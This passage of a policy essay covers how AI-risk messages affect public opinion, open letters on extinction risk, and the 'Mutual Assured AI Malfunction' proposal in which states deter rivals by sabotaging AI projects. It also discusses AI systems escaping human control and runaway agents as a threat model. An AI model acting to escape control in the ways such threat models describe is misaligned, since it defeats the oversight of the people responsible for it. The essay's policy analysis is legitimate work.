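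A 2019 American experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested arguments about an AI arms race. All participants first read that such a race was beginning. Some then read a national security official's argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to the good of all humanity. A control group read nothing more.

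Only Musk's message had a clear effect, a 27 per cent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The nationalist message and the appeal to common humanity changed little. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing strategic-stability framing with a humanitarian alternative, but the comparison is imperfect because both warnings mentioned war and they came from different celebrities. The test measured views on military spending and on cooperation with China, not support for a treaty, which might have responded differently.

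Horowitz had found that people objected less to autonomous weapons when they heard that adversaries were building them. The results are compatible, because news of a rival's progress makes people want to keep up, while a warning that the race itself could end in disaster gives them a reason to stop. Campaigners who mention the rivalry without explaining the danger may therefore weaken support for restrictions.

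More recent evidence on the race comes mostly from polls, whose results depend heavily on wording. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in 2024, America's New Majority Project found that Americans were more likely to see Chinese leadership in AI, rather than rapid development at home, as the greater risk to their safety. It concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development.

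Some of these polls come from groups with an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear for their work and copyrights. Pew Research Center (2026), which has no such stake, found that 43 per cent of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. The figure was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats.

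Security arguments may be most useful for reaching Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72 per cent of Republicans supported controls on AI exports to adversaries, compared with 61 per cent of Democrats. Democrats were slightly more supportive of coordinating standards with allies. These differences are modest, and majorities in both parties supported nearly every restriction in the survey.

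Some of the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their fear of China, which opponents of regulation often appeal to, had become a reason to want a treaty that would bind both countries. This view came from only a few men, and a representative survey would be needed to show how common it is.

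Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide broader evidence from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. International rules also had an advantage over national ones, but it was only about a quarter as large. That advantage was greater for AI in warfare.

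The two countries that matter most were exceptions to the preference for international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. As with nuclear weapons, international limits appealed most in countries with the least to give up. However, the proposals did not include the point that a treaty might restrain a rival, so they did not test the conservative men's reasoning.

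### Is a present harm the same subject?

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none.

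The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely throughout. Readers in one experiment rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this effect did not appear in the largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and policies, but their article focuses on beliefs.

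Even if the public can worry about both dangers, extinction warnings could still distract governments and charities, which have limited money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats this as an open question.

Many campaigners hope for the opposite effect, that concern about present harms will lead to protection against a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger about chatbots and suicide could produce compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which might also reduce larger risks. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental cause. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

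Messages about jobs and children are humanitarian because they start from harm to people, but they differ from humanitarian arguments against weapons. A landmine victim has suffered the injury that the ban is meant to prevent, and a Hiroshima survivor can describe what another nuclear attack would do. A worker who loses a job to AI has not experienced a smaller version of human extinction. Messages about jobs therefore mostly change the subject from catastrophic risk, even if they bring people into the same coalition.

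A practical check is whether the obvious remedy for the present harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Retraining displaced workers or keeping children away from chatbots would not. Testing powerful models before release might, if the tests covered dangerous abilities as well as child safety. A campaign can also lose supporters when the remedy is too narrow, as happened with the 1963 test ban.

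Local opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, carries the same risk, because a company can answer complaints about noise and electricity by building elsewhere, much as Nixon moved anti-missile sites away from the cities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area. In the AI Policy Institute survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, so some opponents evidently cared about the AI as well as the building.

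The messages about weapons of mass destruction are closer to humanitarian framing of a catastrophe, because they warn of the deaths that regulation would be meant to prevent. They also did better than the messages about existential risk and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who wants to talk about catastrophe without changing the subject could therefore begin by describing an attack with a biological weapon made using AI. This would leave out the danger of AI escaping human control, which the Hugging Face incident introduces better.

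## The policy record: appeals about catastrophic AI risk and what governments did

Since 2023 campaigners have also taken their warnings about AI directly to governments, mostly in open letters written on behalf of humanity. Governments have acted, but they have usually cited national security as the reason, and they have restricted much less than the campaigners asked for.

### Appeals on behalf of humanity

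In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the bolder claim that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War".

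The comparison was a kind of grafting, since it tied an unfamiliar danger to one people already feared. But the sentence did not blame anyone or propose a policy, two of the four things Entman thought a frame can do. This probably made it easier for people building the technology to sign. The nuclear powers had likewise accepted the NPT's 2010 sentence on humanitarian consequences, which placed no new obligations on them.

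Later appeals were more demanding. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) gives the aim as preventing "the most severe risks to humanity and global stability", which combines the humanitarian and strategic-stability framings. The campaign quotes one supporter, Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The campaign set a deadline of the end of 2026. In the last weeks of that year, Britain was still proposing principles for an agreement in 2027.

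A month after the red lines appeal, the Future of Life Institute, which had released *Slaughterbots*, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* blames technology companies for working without guardrails or public consent. It warns of lost jobs, lost freedoms, damage to human dignity, threats to national security and extinction. As with the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, the long list lets people with little in common support the same text. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump,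 among the signatories.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He issued it in May 2026, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). That October he told AI scientists that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said many of the right ethical principles were already known and the world needed institutions to apply them, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). His argument is close to the dignity argument against autonomous weapons. People can accept it without believing any forecast of extinction, though they may then see less urgency to act.

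### Deterrence by sabotage

The fullest stability argument came from the head of the organisation behind the extinction statement. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the reasoning and answered its critics. It has five steps:

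1. Once AI systems can carry out AI research without people, a small lead could quickly become a very large one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion".
2. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, such as far better missile defences.
3. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use this power. If the country lost control of the system, they would be in danger too, and so would its allies.
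4. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed. They have the means, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, and it depends on poorly secured companies and fragile supplies of chips.
5. Each government, expecting sabotage, would avoid the kinds of development most likely to provoke it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could arise by itself but would need care to stay stable. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and in what order they would escalate, from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They also recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that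 a rival panics.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage (MAIM) as one of several possible futures and compares it to the ABM Treaty. The treaty left cities open to attack, and MAIM would leave AI projects open to sabotage so that neither country could win the race.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence on crisis stability, however, because it works only if a government can destroy a rival's project by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They compare their proposal with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and they hope it will hold for some years until governments can verify each other's conduct.

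### Thresholds, visibility and escalation

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI tends to improve at many things together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

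Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors would be a clear enough threshold, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They also argue that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

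That example is weaker than it looks, because everybody would notice a national blackout, while companies automate research gradually and internally. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning described a trend, and a government would struggle to decide at what point that trend justified an attack.

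Poor visibility makes the problem worse, because spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less money and equipment than its American rivals. Arnold also worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Spying might also raise tensions, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

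A simple example shows why such uncertainty is dangerous. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be 20 times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start. If sabotage were certain to work, the government would do better to attack whenever it thought there was more than a 5 per cent chance that its rival was about to succeed. If sabotage worked only one time in four, the threshold would be 20 per cent. More reliable sabotage would deter a rival more effectively, but it would also tempt a frightened government to attack on weaker evidence.

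Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet a government needs inspections, or something like them, to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be much more provocative.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that false alarms and missed breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They are partly right. A government that feared domination might attack a data centre even if nobody had written a theory about it, and talks about thresholds could make that less likely. But they do not show that the talks would succeed, and publicly treating sabotage as legitimate could also make governments quicker to use it.

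The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a country loses roughly as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than end them, because developers can restore a saved copy of a model and rebuild damaged equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept going.

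A government that wanted to threaten something worse than delay would have to consider targets beyond AI, which would carry a greater risk of war. Even a limited attack might bring a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk nuclear retaliation by striking an American data centre. If they are right, China's threat to strike one would do little to deter the United States.

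Hendrycks and Khoja say that the proposal would be useful even if it did not stop every project. A determined government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would at least know its intentions. But slowing a rival is a more modest goal than deterring it, and the extra time helps only if governments use it to negotiate something more reliable.

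### What governments did

None of the main government measures of 2025 and 2026 included a public threat of sabotage or a prohibition on superintelligence. On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

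Kyle also gave economic reasons, saying the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The UK government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release. Kyle's statement to Parliament, which a minister repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), presented reducing risk as a condition for prosperity. Britain had just declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

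The new framing was a setback for people concerned about present harms. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer deal with "bias or freedom of speech", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that it had always focused on security. Catastrophic risk remained a government concern after the change. In the ministerial statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

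No AI disaster preceded the announcement. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted growth and found security easier than safety to combine with it. Officials changed the framing for their own purposes, and there is little sign that campaigners persuaded them to.

The American government went further in June 2026, using national security tools. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About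 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has one in practice.

AI's improved ability to hack is a more plausible reason for these measures than the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened in July, too late to have prompted them. In April Anthropic had limited access to its new Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Officials may also have wanted to keep a valuable technology from China. They were still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more. Both would be security motives that don't depend on fear of extinction.

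On 29 September 2026 several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

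The accord came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident may have made companies and officials more willing to act. Commercial interests could have produced the same result. A company that already employs a safety team loses little by promising to have one, and a voluntary promise may help it avoid a stricter law. Critics will be able to judge the accord better once the auditors report, if their reports become public.

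On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

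Burnham relied heavily on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and might not be adequate for much more capable systems, but called its overall conclusion highly uncertain. He had also spoken two days earlier to Demis Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A cyberattack had just forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. According to The Straits Times, he also claimed that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

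The attack explains the timing of some of his promises better than others. He ordered reviews of the government's cyber defences and promised to pass a bill with tougher security rules for essential services, both natural responses to hacking. But people had apparently directed the attack, so it was not an example of AI escaping human control. His proposal on human control followed more directly from the institute's letter. Like Meselson with Nixon's officials, experts inside government had an influence that is hard to find for open letters.

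Burnham spoke of control and public benefit, and said that it was not "all doom". Both framings give some support to the principle of human control, as they do in the debates on autonomous weapons and in the statement by Biden and Xi. The principle is also general enough for a government to accept without deciding which AI systems to stop. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. British companies therefore face no new limits on development for now.

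Governments may have been influenced by warnings they did not acknowledge. The 2023 statement made extinction a respectable subject for ministers and could have helped experts get a hearing later. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, but that growth coincided with better models, serious incidents and more lobbying, and the public appeals had begun much earlier.

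### How far AI resembles a weapon

Campaigners who borrow from earlier weapons bans assume that advanced AI is similar in the ways that matter. One difference is the lack of identifiable victims, and extinction would leave no survivors to testify. The ban on blinding lasers shows that a campaign can succeed before there are many victims if people can easily imagine the injury. People find it harder to imagine how software could kill everyone. Cyberattacks and runaway agents have made part of the danger more concrete, though their victims so far have mostly lost data, money or access to services.

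A ban also needs a category that governments can recognise. "No gas" was simple enough for enemies to observe during a war. Superintelligence is easy to describe but hard to identify until somebody has built it, and by then a ban may be too late. The American government now also uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so people may think a ban on superintelligence covers ordinary software such as spelling checkers.

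MIRI proposes restricting what developers need rather than what their systems can do. Governments would control the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computers in data centres, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium. They could then act earlier and with better information. However, these controls would also delay useful AI, and inventions like DeepSeek's could gradually reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

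Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments commissioned the nuclear and biological weapons of the Cold War. Nixon could end the American biological programme by announcing it because the government ran the programme. A president who wants to stop an AI project has to overcome opposition from shareholders, customers and perhaps courts. MIRI also warns that officials may leave companies alone because they fear hurting the country's best chance of winning the AI race.

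In another respect, private ownership makes control easier, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without a treaty. The American government, for example, made Anthropic withdraw two models. Companies can also help to design rules, as Monsanto and DuPont did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But chemical companies earned little from poison gas and wanted to protect their other products, whereas the system that worries campaigners may be the product an AI company most wants to sell.

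AI's civilian benefits make it more like chemicals and nuclear energy than landmines, which have none. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets industry use many dangerous substances for peaceful purposes. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction when it argues that AI tools can help solve major problems without superintelligence. Burnham also combined his warning with hopes for medicine and jobs.

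Such a line is harder to draw for AI because the same ability can serve both purposes. A system that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them. A rule based on purpose would address misuse, but not a system that escaped control while doing legitimate medical research. Campaigners who fear loss of control therefore need limits on how capable or independent a system may be, and these would block more beneficial uses than the ban on gas did.

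The comparison with nuclear weapons helps AI campaigners most when they argue that the technology endangers its owner. A superintelligence might harm the country that built it, which a missile in a silo is unlikely to do, so a government has a selfish reason for caution even if it cares little about foreigners. Nuclear winter gave the superpowers a similar reason, but that danger depended on their fighting a war, while an AI system could get out of control in peacetime.

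That reason is weaker for a country racing a rival to build superintelligence. Suppose each country would run a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its system, with disastrous results for both. If only one stops, it still faces the 10 per cent risk from its rival's system, and it also loses the race. The danger disappears only if both stop. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons made sense whatever other countries did, but a country that gave up superintelligence on its own would gain much less protection, unless its project was in the lead or its restraint persuaded its rival to stop.

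All of this assumes leaders believe the 10 per cent figure. If they think only their rival's engineers are reckless, the same danger becomes a reason to finish first.

### Racing or mutual limits

Evidence about which arguments persuade legislators is thin and mostly anecdotal. One advocate who talks to American policymakers tentatively recommends saying that AI could cause a national security emergency or overthrow the government. In the advocate's experience, most policymakers see little difference between such an emergency and everyone dying. But they may imagine a war with China instead of a system that nobody controls, and the advocate then has to explain the actual danger.

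This misunderstanding points to the main drawback of the security framing. A government that sees AI as a decisive weapon can conclude that it must have the weapon first. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the decision as a trade-off between the benefits of moving first and the risks of rushing. Any argument that makes superintelligence sound more powerful makes both the benefits and the risks look larger, so it can encourage acceleration as easily as caution.

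Even the proposal for mutual sabotage can be read this way. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version for general readers, its supporters describe it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrain rivals as well as to prevent escalation. An American official could accept the threat against Chinese projects and ignore the limit on American ones. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by protecting and concealing its data centres, threatening massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them, and keeping open the possibility of a decisive victory. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

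Supporters of the security framing reply that it can also justify mutual limits, as it did in 1972. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals who can damage each other's projects to prefer inspections to endless sabotage, and suggest checking chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His proposal is still a security argument, but it does not require either government to accept an attack as legitimate.

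Stability and restraint do not always go together, however. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, much as protected missiles would have allowed it to withstand a first strike. A country that did not expect to lose everything by coming second would have less reason to race or to attack. But Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Their strategy could reduce the risk of war while companies kept building systems that might escape control.

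A government that mainly fears its rival can therefore settle for resilience or a lead over that rival. It has a reason to want mutual limits on development only if it also fears what its own companies might build. That fear could also make an agreement easier to defend at home. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American leaders who slowed AI under a Chinese threat might seem to have given in to blackmail, but could present the limits as self-protection if the system endangered Americans.
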